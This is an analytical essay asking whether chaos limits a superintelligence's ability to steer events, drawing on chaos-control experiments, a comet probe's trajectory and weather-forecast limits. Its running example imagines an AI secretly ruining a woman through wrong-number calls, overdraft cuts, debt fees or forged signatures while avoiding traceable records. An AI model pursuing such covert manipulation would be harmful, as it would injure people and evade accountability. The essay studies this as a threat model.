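*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the critics' reasoning would also rule out human planning. The critics argue that a superintelligence is impossible because plans require prediction, and chaotic systems are both common and unpredictable, so planning can only go so far. Replacing "superintelligence" with "humans" makes the conclusion plainly false, so at least one step in the argument must be wrong.

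A defender could answer that humans have already found nearly all the regularity in the world, leaving only chaos for a superintelligence to find. According to the reply, this would be very hard to establish, because any proof would have to allow for the large further progress that people expect humans to make by themselves. Without a proof, one can only guess how much regularity remains, and in the reply's view there is no principled reason to guess "not much".

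This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that chaos makes superintelligence impossible or harmless. Heninger and Johnson don't think so. They say that performance on some tasks has a low ceiling, but that many others probably leave ample room for improvement. A commenter on their post thought they had confused matters by discussing omniscience and room for improvement together. The commenter believed that a superintelligence would far surpass humans without being omniscient, and imagined an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually able people, each thinking at a hundred times normal speed. Such an AI would be overwhelmingly powerful but still unable to predict a pinball's twentieth bounce.

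The substitution also gives a different result when the claim is about steering through chance. A critic might argue that no planner can direct a woman's life with a wrong-number call, because the planner would have to foresee the call's effects through a long chaotic stretch, and no planner can do that. If we put humans in the planner's place, the conclusion is that humans can't direct one another's lives with wrong-number calls, which is true. People influence each other all the time, but they do it with things like job offers, loans and lies.

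The narrower argument therefore passes the test that the broader one fails. It could still be wrong, because a superintelligence would predict further ahead than a human and might find chains of events that are less chaotic than they look.

### Avoiding the disks and playing through them

One reader objected that expert players avoid the unstable part of the board, which isn't the same as controlling it. Branwen replied that control usually looks like this, and that only a fool gets into a situation that takes genius to handle when avoiding it would have given the same result.

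An AI that followed this sound advice would bribe the cook rather than phone Tbilisi. Branwen's defence of superintelligence makes it more believable that a capable system could get the outcome it wants by some means, but less believable that it would use small chance events.

Pinball would support the stronger claim only if a player could shoot the ball in among the disks, take their hands off the flippers, and correctly predict where it would come out. Experts take care not to play this way.

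Over a few bounces this is possible. To move the ball 2 cm from where it would otherwise be after five bounces, the player must shift the launch by

2 cm/5⁵ ≈ 0.006 mm.

If the launcher is accurate to 0.001 mm, its error will have grown to about 3 mm by then, so the player can make the ball hit a disk or miss it. One bounce later the error is 1.6 cm, almost the radius of a disk, and the player is close to guessing. As in the doubling map, the player can choose the result with a change too small to see, but only five bounces ahead. A launcher with atomic precision would extend this to about ten or eleven bounces.

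A system that wanted to ruin a particular woman could use methods that work like the ramps. It might persuade her bank to cut her overdraft, or get an expensive loan offer to her in a week when she was short of cash. Either would do much the same harm whichever train she caught. But both would leave letters and records with somebody's name on them, so the system would lose the secrecy it had with the phone call. The more a plan relies on events that look like accidents, the more of its steps are hard to predict, like the ball's path through the disks.

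In the comments on Heninger and Johnson's post, one reader proposed calling chaotic systems "steerable systems", arguing that a controller with even weak influence and enough precision could largely determine such a system's state as far ahead as it liked. Another reader agreed, but only if the controller keeps intervening, as the player must to keep the ball among the disks all day.

A further objection was that people, unlike the ball in Heninger's game, can counteract a planner's influence. Someone who is closer to events and reacts faster can cancel a distant planner's disturbance with much less intelligence than the planner needed to create it. A woman who checks her account every evening and rings her brother when it is low does this without knowing that anyone is working against her. People can also make themselves hard to predict by basing some of their decisions on good random numbers.

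Pinball players can influence the bounces themselves by nudging the machine, giving the cabinet a small shove as the ball strikes an obstacle. The shove has to be hard enough to change the bounce but gentle enough not to set off the tilt sensor, which would make them lose the ball. Good players rely on nudging, but they do it while watching the ball, and only to change a bounce that is about to happen, never one twelve bounces ahead.

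## A metal ribbon and a comet probe: chaotic systems steered by small pushes

Good pinball players keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the board. A more ambitious idea is to leave a system chaotic and steer it with pushes that are small compared with its own motion. The mathematician John von Neumann hoped to do this with the weather. According to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022), his funding application for the weather forecasts run on the early ENIAC computer in 1950 listed weather modification as a possible result.

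People often credit von Neumann with the slogan "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces the words to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who was summarising from memory a talk von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950.

Dyson thought the hope was a mistake. In his 1985 lectures, he said that chaotic motion is "generally neither predictable nor controllable" (quoted in Dubé and Després, *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, 2000), because a small disturbance only turns one chaotic motion into another, never into a stable one. Dubé and Després say this was the usual view until 1990.

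Dyson's reasoning is sound for a single push, but in 1990 three researchers at the University of Maryland showed that repeated corrections give a different result.

### Holding a system on a repeating orbit

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) describes a method that relies on unstable repeating orbits. For example, starting from exactly 1/3, the doubling map alternates between 2/3 and 1/3 for ever. This orbit is unstable because a number that starts slightly away from 1/3 soon wanders off. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many such orbits and eventually comes close to each of them. The method has four steps.

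1. Record the system as it runs freely, and find a repeating orbit in the record.
2. Work out from the data how fast the system leaves that orbit, and how the orbit shifts when some adjustable setting changes slightly.
3. Wait until the system comes close to the orbit by itself.
4. Change the setting by just enough to bring the system back towards the orbit, and do this again whenever it starts to leave.

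The controller doesn't need the system's equations. It may not even need to measure every variable, because one variable's current reading and a few of its earlier readings can replace measurements of the others.

Dubé and Després compare controlling a system with two variables to bringing a ball bearing to rest on a saddle. The ball rolls towards the centre along one direction and away from it along the other, so the controller only has to correct the motion away from the centre.

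The logistic map makes a good worked example. It turns a number x between 0 and 1 into px(1 − x), where p is the setting that the controller can adjust. At p = 3.9 the map is chaotic. Its simplest repeating orbit is a fixed point, a number that the map turns into itself:

x* = 1 − 1/3.9 ≈ 0.7436.

The slope of the map at this point is 2 − 3.9 = −1.9, so a small deviation nearly doubles at each step and switches to the other side of the fixed point. If x is 0.001 too high, it will be 0.0019 too low one step later. Within about nine steps, x will be far from the fixed point.

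Changing p also moves the next value of x, by x*(1 − x*) ≈ 0.19 times the change. For small deviations, the two effects add up:

next deviation ≈ −1.9 × (present deviation) + 0.19 × (change in p).

To make the next deviation zero, the controller changes p by about ten times the present deviation. A deviation of 0.001 needs a change in p of about 0.01, from 3.9 to 3.91, or a quarter of one per cent. The formula is approximate, so a deviation of about 0.000009 remains after the step. The next correction is more than a hundred times smaller than the first.

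The smaller the permitted pushes, the longer a controller has to wait before it can act. A controller that can change p by at most 0.01 can hold the number at the fixed point only once it comes within about 0.001 of that point. If the number were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that would happen about once in 500 steps. *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) shows that in a system with one variable, halving the largest permitted push doubles the average wait. Its formula makes the wait about 2.3 times as long in the two-variable Hénon map, which Ott and colleagues used as their test case.

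Noise also limits how small the pushes can be. In the logistic example, random knocks smaller than 0.001 have no lasting effect, because the next change in p can cancel them. A larger knock can put the number out of reach of the controller, which must then wait for it to return. When Ott and colleagues added noise to the Hénon map, the system stayed near the chosen orbit most of the time but occasionally burst away from it, less often when the noise was weaker.

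Despite these limits, the controller of a chaotic system can choose among many orbits. Dubé and Després held the logistic map at p = 3.8 on orbits that repeat after 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 steps, one after another, for 2,000 steps each. They never changed p by more than 0.1%. Whenever they stopped holding the map on one orbit, its chaotic motion eventually brought the number close to the next. In a system already settled in a stable cycle, changes this small would have altered the cycle only slightly.

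The choice of orbit matters when some are more useful than others. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, 2006), an encyclopedia article that shares its title with the 1990 paper, gives the example of a chemical reactor whose output varies chaotically. Under suitable conditions, the reactor's average output is a weighted average of what it would produce on each of its repeating orbits, so some orbits must do better than the chaotic motion. Small, well-timed turns of a valve could keep the reactor on one of them. But the controller can only choose among orbits the reactor already has.

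### The ribbon

Ditto, Rauseo and Spano ran the first laboratory test of the method later in 1990, on a strip of metal that becomes stiffer or more flexible as the magnetic field around it changes. Boccaletti and colleagues describe a ribbon 10 cm long, 3 mm wide and 0.025 mm thick, with its lowest 3.5 cm held in a clamp. A magnetic field that oscillated 0.85 times a second made the free part sway chaotically.

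An optical sensor recorded the ribbon's position once per cycle. The experimenters had no equations for the ribbon, but from 2,350 readings, taken over about 46 minutes, they identified an orbit that repeated every cycle and measured how the ribbon moved near it. Their computer then made small adjustments to the steady part of the magnetic field, which kept the ribbon on that orbit for more than 200,000 cycles, or about 64 hours. They could also hold the ribbon on an orbit that repeated every two cycles, and switch between the two orbits at will.

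The pushes were small but noticeable. Boccaletti and colleagues put the largest at 9% of the unperturbed dynamics. Other groups later controlled an electronic circuit with changes of about 0.5% for simple orbits and about 10% for complicated ones.

An ordinary sensor was enough to keep the ribbon on its orbit for that long, but only because the corrections were repeated. For comparison, keeping the logistic map's number near its fixed point for 200,000 steps without corrections would require setting the starting value correctly to more than 55,000 decimal places, which nobody could do for a physical ribbon.

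The equivalent in a person's life would be keeping a woman in debt when she already owes money, perhaps by adding a small fee whenever she has nearly paid it off. That would take regular information about her balance and regular chances to act on it, both of which her bank has.

### Sending a system to a distant target

Ott distinguishes between improving a system that is already running steadily and targeting, which means moving a system quickly from its present state to a chosen one. Steering the woman in the example through wrong-number calls would require targeting, since she starts out solvent and would have to end up in a different state. Targeting directly uses the sensitivity to small causes that the argument about steering a life relies on.

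Shinbrot, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke published a targeting method in 1990. The doubling map shows why it can be so fast. Suppose the controller wants the number to land in a slot one-thousandth as wide as the whole range. Without any push, the number lands there about once in 1,000 steps. If the controller can add any amount up to 1/1,000 at the start, the possible starting numbers fill a short interval that doubles in width at each step. After ten steps the interval is 1,024 times as wide and covers the whole range, so at least one of the permitted pushes leads to the slot, though the controller has to work out which one.

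In general, the permitted pushes can reach almost anywhere after a time of roughly

(1/λ) ln(1/δ),

where λ is the growth rate of error and δ is the largest permitted push, as a fraction of the whole range. Many chaotic systems also have directions in which differences shrink. In those systems, the 1990 method also follows the target backwards in time, which stretches it along the shrinking directions, and looks for a point where the stretched target crosses the set of futures that the pushes can reach. This adds a time that grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the width of the target. The time that chance alone would take grows much faster, as a power of 1/ε, so targeting saves most when the target is small.

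Targeting can bring a chaotic system to a chosen state far sooner than chance would. In one simulated flow in *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992), it cut the time needed to come near the target from about ten billion units to about ten. In a simulation of two linked rods that receive regular kicks, targeting took about 12 steps on average, while chance took 10,000 or more. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues reported the first test on a real chaotic system in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (1992).

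Steering this quickly requires precise measurement. In the doubling-map example, any error in measuring the starting number also grows 1,024 times in ten steps, and it must still be smaller than the target slot at the end. The controller therefore has to measure the starting number to about one part in a million, which is the size of the push multiplied by the width of the target. If either becomes ten times smaller, the measurement must be ten times more precise. A plan to produce one specific event with one phone call combines a very small push with a very narrow target, so it would require extremely precise measurement.

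Targeting also works only for states that the system can reach with small pushes, so it can't produce a state that the system's own laws rule out. In the doubling map, the number would have landed in the slot eventually without the push, which only makes it land there sooner.

### The flight to comet Giacobini-Zinner

Ott's example of targeting outside the laboratory is a spacecraft. NASA launched ISEE-3 in August 1978 to study the solar wind, the stream of particles from the Sun, from a point between the Sun and the Earth. In 1982, NASA decided to send it to comet Giacobini-Zinner, after the NASA scientist Robert Farquhar proposed the idea. A spacecraft pulled by both the Earth and the Moon can follow a chaotic path, so a small change of speed at the right place can send it somewhere quite different.

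NASA dates the probe's departure to 10 June 1982. Over the next 18 months it made long loops around the Earth and the Moon, changing course each of the five times it flew past the Moon. The last flyby, on 22 December 1983, took it within 120 km of the lunar surface and sent it towards the comet. It passed 7,862 km from the comet in September 1985. Farquhar (1998), in *The Flight of ISEE-3/ICE*, calls this the first encounter with a comet.

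By the standards of the steering argument, this was the strongest kind of success. The controllers chose a particular event more than three years in advance and made it happen, using a path that was chaotic for part of the way. But they had to correct the path many times. LePage's *The ICE mission* counts 37 engine firings in those 18 months, as does HyperPhysics' *Comet Giacobini-Zinner*, although another history mentions only 15.

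The probe also had more fuel than is usually reported. According to Drew Ex Machina's *ICE* (2015), about three-quarters of the original 91 kg was left when the new mission began, or some 68 kg in a craft that weighed 478 kg at launch. Ott, however, writes that only a small amount remained. The Moon's gravity did much to redirect the probe, but the controllers also had plenty of fuel to correct errors.

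They also knew very accurately where the probe was. *Trajectory determination support and analysis for ISEE-3 from halo orbit to escape* (1984) describes a plan to track the probe from three ground stations, usually for 21 days at a time. The resulting estimates were accurate to within 0.1 to 10 km in position and 0.3 to 2 cm per second in speed.

Even with this accuracy, a single push would not have been enough. An error of 0.3 cm per second, left uncorrected for the 560 days between the first engine firing and the last lunar flyby, adds up to about 145 km, and the flyby was only 120 km above the surface. The actual error would have been larger, because each earlier pass by the Moon would have amplified it. The Christian Science Monitor's *NASA craft to rendezvous with a comet* reports that von Rosenvinge compared the precision of the last pass to that of jumping off a high platform into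 six feet of water.

The controllers could plan the probe's route to within a few kilometres, but precise steering could not remove every danger. LePage explains that the probe's battery was dead, so it had no power during its 28 minutes in the Moon's shadow. Its fuel could have frozen and burst the pipes.

### One push at a tipping point

In some systems, a single small push at the right time can be enough to change the outcome. *Controlling systems that drift through a tipping point* (Nishikawa and Ott, 2014) examines systems in which a slow change in conditions destroys the state where the system has been resting. The system then has to settle into another state, and small disturbances can determine which one.

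They simulated a one-variable system with two possible final states, one desirable and one undesirable, and added random noise at every step. For runs heading for the undesirable state, they looked for the smallest single push that would send the system to the desirable one with a probability above 90%. At the best moment, the push had to be 3.3 to 9.8 times as large as the noise, depending on the noise level.

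A push before the tipping point was of little use, because noise could undo it as the system passed that point. For some noise levels, the push needed was smallest during a short period that began some time after the tipping point.

This result is closer than the ribbon or the probe to the kind of control the steering argument requires, because the controller acts once and brings about a broad outcome. A woman who has just lost her job might be in a similar position. For a few weeks, an unexpected bill or an early interview could decide whether she falls into debt. Before she lost the job, the same bill might have made no difference.

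But this was a perfect-model experiment, a simulation in which the controller has the exact state and laws of the system it steers. Nishikawa and Ott say that their method requires an accurate model, and that nobody has one yet for some systems of interest, such as the climate. Their system also had only about 86 steps between the tipping point and the end of the slow change. To choose the right push for the woman, a controller would need to know how her next few weeks would go with and without the bill.

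### What control costs in information

Repeated correction of the doubling map takes one bit of information per step. The logistic map needs slightly less at its fixed point, where it stretches small differences by a factor of 1.9 instead of 2. Suppose the controller knows only that x lies somewhere in an interval of width w around the fixed point. One step later, the map has stretched the interval to 1.9w. A message of R bits can tell the controller which of 2ᴿ equal parts of the interval contains the number. To stop its uncertainty from growing, the controller needs 2ᴿ to be at least 1.9, so that

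R ≥ log₂ 1.9 ≈ 0.93 bits per step.

Control engineers call this the data-rate theorem. In a linear system with several unstable directions, the minimum data rate is the sum of the logarithms of their growth factors. A controller that receives less data than this loses track of the system, however well it uses the data.

The amount of data needed is small. Keeping the logistic map at its fixed point for 200,000 steps takes about 185,000 bits, or 23 kilobytes, less than most photographs on a phone. But the data has to arrive on time and describe the right thing. A system that reads every message a woman sends receives far more than 23 kilobytes, but it may not learn the one fact that matters that day, such as whether her brother is going to ring.

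Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a more general limit in 2000. They compared controllers that measure a system before acting with controllers that act blind, and counted how many bits of uncertainty about the system's final state each could remove. Their result is

removed with measurement ≤ most that a blind controller can remove + information from the measurement.

A coin lies under a cup, equally likely to be heads or tails, and a controller wants it heads up. If the controller can only turn the coin over or leave it alone, acting without looking leaves the odds even. One look provides one bit of information, which is enough to make heads certain. But a controller who can replace the coin with another one, heads up, doesn't need to look.

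Small pushes leave most of a situation unchanged, so a controller that relies on them has to know what the situation is. A wrong-number call is like turning the coin over, because whether it helps or harms the plan depends on what is happening when the phone rings. Forging a woman's signature on a loan agreement is more like replacing the coin. The forger needs to know much less about her, because forgery works in almost any situation she might be in.

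### Pushes smaller than the noise

The fixed-point method fails if the noise regularly pushes the system further than the controller can push it back. A more recent method, partial control, can work even when the noise is stronger than the controller. It aims only to keep the system out of a bad region, without choosing where else it goes.

A simple map shows how this is possible. If a number is in the lower half of the range from 0 to 1, the map triples it. If it is in the upper half, the map replaces it with three times its distance from 1. Any number between 1/3 and 2/3 lands above 1, and we count it as lost. Both 1/6 and 5/6 land exactly on 1/2.

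If the number is at 1/6 or 5/6, the map takes it to 1/2. Noise then moves it by up to 0.5 in either direction, so it could land anywhere between 0 and 1. The controller then moves it to the nearer of 1/6 and 5/6, a distance of at most 1/3. Repeating this keeps the number between 0 and 1 indefinitely, although the noise is one and a half times as strong as the controller's largest push. The smaller pushes are enough because the controller moves the number to the nearer of two safe points instead of undoing the noise, and the noise often carries the number towards one of those points.

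In *Partial control of chaos*, Capeáns, Sabuco and Sanjuán (2018) apply the idea to systems where the safe places are much harder to find. One is a version of the Hénon map in which almost every starting point moves chaotically for a while and then runs off towards infinity. Their algorithm starts with a large square of possible states. It deletes every state from which the permitted noise could take the system too far for the controller to return it to a remaining state. It then repeats the test on what is left, since each deletion can make other states unsafe. After 12 rounds, no more states needed deleting. The remaining states form an intricate pattern of strips, and the controller can keep the system among them indefinitely with pushes of at most 0.18, even though the noise can be as large as 0.3.

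In a simulated oscillator, the pushes were again about 0.6 times the size of the noise. In an ecological model that Capeáns and colleagues mention, a species dies out if the system leaves the chaotic region, so even this limited kind of control could be valuable.

Partial control could also be useful to a system trying to keep a woman in debt. The system could let her have some good luck, as long as no run of luck got her out of debt. It wouldn't matter which debts she had or how she came by them. Partial control suggests that steering to such a broad outcome might take less force than one would expect. But the controller must be able to see the effect of each disturbance before it chooses its push, and it must work out beforehand which states are safe.

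### What made these systems controllable

Only a few variables matter in the ribbon and the logistic map, but systems with more can sometimes be controlled too. Boccaletti and colleagues describe a laser with many interacting modes that experimenters stabilised with brief, regular kicks. When the laser's chaos was strong, however, the experimenters lost control if the power supplied to it changed. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues considered control an open question for systems where chaotic patterns spread through space, such as turbulent fluids.

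Ott and colleagues speculated in 1990 that brains might use chaos to switch flexibly between kinds of behaviour. Ten years later, Dubé and Després reported that early euphoria about applying chaos control to the brain had given way to "a healthy skepticism". Complex natural systems are noisy and partly random, and they may not be chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

The controllers also had good models. The ISEE-3 team could use the laws of gravity to predict where each manoeuvre would lead. Ditto, Rauseo and Spano had no such laws for their ribbon, but they could learn what they needed because it kept returning to nearly the same state. A person's life does this much less often. A system could learn from other people instead, but what happens to most women who miss a loan payment may be a poor predictor of what will happen to a particular one.

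Computing speed would be the easiest requirement for a superintelligence to meet, provided it can keep making corrections. The ribbon's computer needed about a thousandth of a cycle to choose each correction. The laser fluctuated as fast as the calculation could be done, or faster, so its controllers used a simpler rule. Debts and friendships change over days or months, so a computer would have ample time between corrections.

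Acting at the right moment is harder. The magnet and the thrusters acted directly on what the controllers wanted to move, and their effects were known. Even in the laboratory, the available pushes are sometimes limited. Researchers who controlled the beat of rabbit heart muscle could bring the next beat forward but could not delay it, though they still held the muscle to a repeating pattern. Someone who can only place wrong-number calls has far less control over a woman's finances than these researchers had over the muscle.

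Conditions can also change during a long campaign. Dubé and Després warn that a system's settings may drift, in which case the controller has to keep updating what it knows about the orbit. The same problem is more severe when steering a woman who changes jobs or moves in with a friend.

Nobody was working against any of these controllers. Partial control could survive some opposition, because its guarantee covers the worst disturbance within the permitted size, whether from chance or an opponent. In the Hénon example, an opponent could push up to 0.3 at every step and still lose to a controller that pushes 0.18, provided the controller always moves second. One disturbance beyond the permitted size can break the guarantee, as when the woman's brother pays off the whole debt.

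## Weather forecasts: whether better knowledge always buys more time

Friedman's decimal-place test depends on whether more precise measurement always lets a forecaster see further ahead. It does in the simple weather model that Lorenz, whose rounded number inspired the test, described in 1963. But in the more complicated model he described in 1969, better measurements can't extend a forecast past a fixed limit.

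### Three variables

The 1963 model describes a fluid that is heated from below and turns over in rolls. *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026) explains that Lorenz took a longer mathematical description of this motion, by Saltzman, and kept only three of its components. X is the speed of the rolls, Y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z measures how far the heat is from being evenly graded between bottom and top. With the usual settings, they change at the rates

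dX/dt = 10(Y − X)

dY/dt = X(28 − Z) − Y

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z.

This system is chaotic, and errors grow at a rate λ of about 0.91 per unit of model time. By the horizon formula, every tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by ln 10/0.91, or about 2.5 units.

In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024), the physicist Tim Palmer uses the 1963 model to show that some situations are easier to predict than others. A small error hardly grows from some starting states, but from others it soon spreads over the model's full range of behavior. Forecasters check which kind of situation they are in by running an ensemble, typically about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If the forecasts stay close together, the weather is predictable for now. A superintelligent system trying to steer events could wait for such a period, but its own small push would then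 hardly grow either.

### Eddies within eddies

Three variables can't represent how motions of different sizes affect each other. A low-pressure system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, and each cloud contains many smaller eddies. In a 1972 talk about whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, Lorenz noted that errors in forecasting the low-pressure system double about every three days, while errors in the clouds double faster and errors in the eddies faster still.

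The 1969 paper behind the talk proposed that, in some fluids, two almost identical states become as different as two randomly chosen states within a certain time, and that this time "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Palmer calls this the real butterfly effect.

Palmer gives the example of a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose the model gives good forecasts for seven days, and a bigger computer then allows boxes half the size. The remaining errors are now in smaller motions. If these errors grow twice as fast, the new model adds only three and a half days. Each further halving adds half as much time as the one before, so even infinitely small boxes would give good forecasts for only 14 days.

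### Adding up the turnover times

The theory of turbulence gives a more realistic figure than Palmer's one half. An eddy's turnover time is roughly its size divided by the speed of the air in it. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, use the standard result that this speed is proportional to the cube root of the eddy's size. The turnover time is then proportional to the size to the power 2/3, and halving the size multiplies it by

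2^(−2/3) ≈ 0.63.

Lorenz's argument, which *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times* sets out in formulas, assumes that the time an error takes to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large is proportional to the turnover time. For simplicity, let it equal the turnover time of the larger eddies, and call the turnover time of the largest eddies T. An error that starts in infinitely small eddies then reaches the largest ones after

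T(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = T/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7T.

If T were five days, the limit would be 13.5 days. If the largest eddies are 1,000 km across, knowing the motion of every eddy down to about 1 km (ten halvings) covers the first ten terms of the sum, which make up 99% of it. Knowing the motion down to a millimetre, a million times finer, would add about three hours. Durran and Weyn (2016) report the same pattern in Lorenz's model, where confining the errors to ever smaller scales did little to extend the forecast.

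The sum has a limit only because smaller eddies turn over faster. Whether they do depends on how wind energy is divided among eddies of different sizes. *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), a presentation from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), gives the energy as proportional to k^(−p), where k is larger for smaller eddies. Halving the size then multiplies the turnover time by 2^((p−3)/2). For p = 5/3, this is the 0.63 used above. For p = 3, it is 1, so each halving adds the same amount of time and the sum grows without limit, as in the 1963 model.

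In the atmosphere, p is about 3 for large weather systems and about 5/3 below roughly 400 km (Selz and Craig, 2026, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*). The limit should therefore still be finite, but 2.7 turnover times is only a rough guide to it. Lorenz's 1969 model also left out some of the processes that drive real weather, as he later acknowledged.

### What nobody had proved

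Fluids follow the Navier–Stokes equations, which contain no randomness. An exactly known starting state should therefore give an exact forecast, but even the smallest error limits the forecast to a couple of weeks. Palmer compares this difference between no error and a tiny one to finding part of a maggot in an apple one has bitten into. The smaller the part left, the more of the maggot one has eaten, but finding no maggot may mean there never was one.

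In 2024, Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations have this property. The question is related to a Clay Mathematics Institute prize problem, which asks whether the equations always have smooth, unique solutions. The evidence for the limit was therefore physical and numerical. In *The real butterfly effect*, Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) concluded from simulations and real forecasts that the effect exists for errors much smaller than weather systems but much larger than the tiniest eddies, which the air's viscosity smooths out. They also found that the effect comes and goes, and that ensembles can give warning of it.

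For errors smaller than the tiniest eddies, the ordinary horizon formula applies again, so more precision can in principle extend the forecast, but only by a tiny amount, because the fastest eddies set the rate at which errors grow. Valadão and colleagues estimate this rate, λ, as √Re/T, where Re, the Reynolds number, measures how weak viscosity is compared with the flow. For a wind of 10 metres per second and eddies a kilometre across, Re is about a billion and T is 100 seconds. The formula then implies that forecasting another 100 seconds ahead would require about 13,700 more decimal places of precision.

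The random motion of molecules disturbs the smallest eddies in the atmosphere, which limits how far ahead even the large ones can be predicted. For any physically possible measurement, then, the atmosphere seems to fall under Friedman's second possibility, in which extra decimal places eventually stop helping.

In Physics Today's *butterfly effects* (2024), Pielke, Shen and Zeng argue that a butterfly's flap can't cause a tornado because friction between air molecules wipes out such a small motion. In a simplified model of turbulence, Valadão and colleagues found that a disturbance in the smallest eddies shrank at first and only later grew, and that molecular noise limited how far it shrank. But by the time a flap's effect starts to grow, unknown disturbances of about the same size are growing alongside it.

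### How much time is left to gain

Forecasters often call a forecast useful as long as the correlation between its predicted departures from normal weather and the actual ones is at least 0.6. By this standard, the AI model Pangu-Weather gives useful forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns up to 9.3 days ahead, according to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026).

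Estimates of the ultimate limit are somewhat longer. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from a model in which errors doubled every five days. A later study found that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In experiments that assumed a perfect model, errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging an ensemble of forecasts may give some skill up to about 23 days. The figures differ partly because researchers disagree about when a forecast becomes useless.

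Selz and Craig tested how much smaller starting errors lengthen a forecast by running ICON, a conventional physics-based model, with errors between 100% and 0.1% of today's. Reducing the errors to about 10% of today's level lengthened the forecast steadily. Below that, each further reduction added less time, and the limit was 12 to 13 days.

A superintelligence with much better instruments and a better model might therefore forecast several days further ahead than people can now, but it could not forecast the weather on a particular day next spring. If a storm that day closed the railway line, a woman might miss a train the system had meant her to catch, and the system could not have predicted this a year earlier, however long it thought. It could change its plan once the storm appeared in the forecast, but a single push made a year ahead would have to work whatever the weather was.

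### AI models without the butterfly effect

AI weather models trained on decades of reconstructed past weather forecast as well as the best physics-based models or better, with far less computing. If they had found a pattern that is hard to see in the equations, the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted might be less strict than Lorenz thought.

In 2023, Selz and Craig tested Pangu-Weather with starting errors a thousand times smaller than usual. Errors this small should grow very fast at first, especially around storm clouds and rain, but in Pangu-Weather they grew slowly. Sidik (2023) notes in *AI meets its match* that this hardly matters for everyday forecasts, because today's measurement errors are so large that they spoil a forecast before the butterfly effect can.

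Selz and Craig's 2026 study compared six AI models with ICON. In ICON's most detailed version, the energy of the difference between forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Pangu-Weather and another model, Aurora, showed no such burst. Taken at face value, their results would mean that forecasts could extend indefinitely if the starting errors were small enough. Some of the other models showed faster early growth, but it was spread evenly over the map instead of concentrated where it was raining. This growth came from rounding errors in the computer chips, and for two of the models it disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on a different kind of processor.

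Newer models designed to produce ensembles do a little better. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues tested four of them in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026). Errors spread from smaller to larger scales, but the models reproduced the rapid initial growth of small errors poorly.

Selz and Craig blame the training data, since even the best reconstruction of past weather contains errors a thousand times larger than the ones they were testing. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also blame the data but emphasise their coarseness. They trained neural networks on an artificial system with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, had no butterfly effect and forecast those variables well. A network trained on the full data had something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

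They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The one-hour version showed small errors growing rapidly, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. Some of that loss may come from feeding the model's own mistakes back into it 24 times for each day it forecasts, so the artificial system gives clearer evidence of the trade-off.

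Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the AI models forecast well partly because they learn the average effect of small motions without representing the motions themselves. Such a model may predict a storm accurately, but it can't show which small disturbance, such as a butterfly's wingbeat, would steer the storm. Similarly, a model that predicts debt from income and age might forecast a woman's finances fairly well and still be useless for choosing a wrong-number call that would change them.

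### Typhoon tracks

Leung (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, reports that small changes to the starting state can alter Pangu-Weather's forecast of a typhoon's track under certain conditions. The main case is Khanun, a 2023 storm that followed an unusual zigzag path. Leung considers it still disputed whether AI weather models lack the butterfly effect.

In *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) searched for the change in starting temperature and wind, within a fixed overall size, that would most alter the forecast of another AI model, FuXi, around a typhoon five days later. For Typhoon Chanthu, the change they found moved the forecast track by more than 1,400 km. The same change moved the track by a similar distance in a physics-based model. Random changes of the same size grew much less in both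 models.

These results are consistent with Selz and Craig's finding that every AI model they tested reproduced the slower growth of large errors. The change to Chanthu's starting state was about as large as today's measurement errors and stretched from the western Pacific to western China. The best change with a quarter of the energy moved the track by less than 400 km. FuXi is therefore sensitive in the ordinary sense, but the results don't show that it has Lorenz's finite limit.

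Across 12 typhoons from 2020 to 2023, FuXi's mean five-day track error was 272 km, compared with 382 km for the European Centre's operational forecasts. The comparison somewhat favours FuXi because it started from a reconstruction of the weather made afterwards, and 12 selected storms are a small sample. An error of 272 km is still easily large enough to put the storm over the wrong city.

### Forecasts made with hindsight

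Vonich and Hakim pose the most direct challenge to the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to forecast weather that had already happened. After each forecast, they compared it with the real weather, calculated how each number in the starting state should change to reduce the error, and adjusted the numbers slightly. They repeated this many times, gradually extending the period the forecast had to match.

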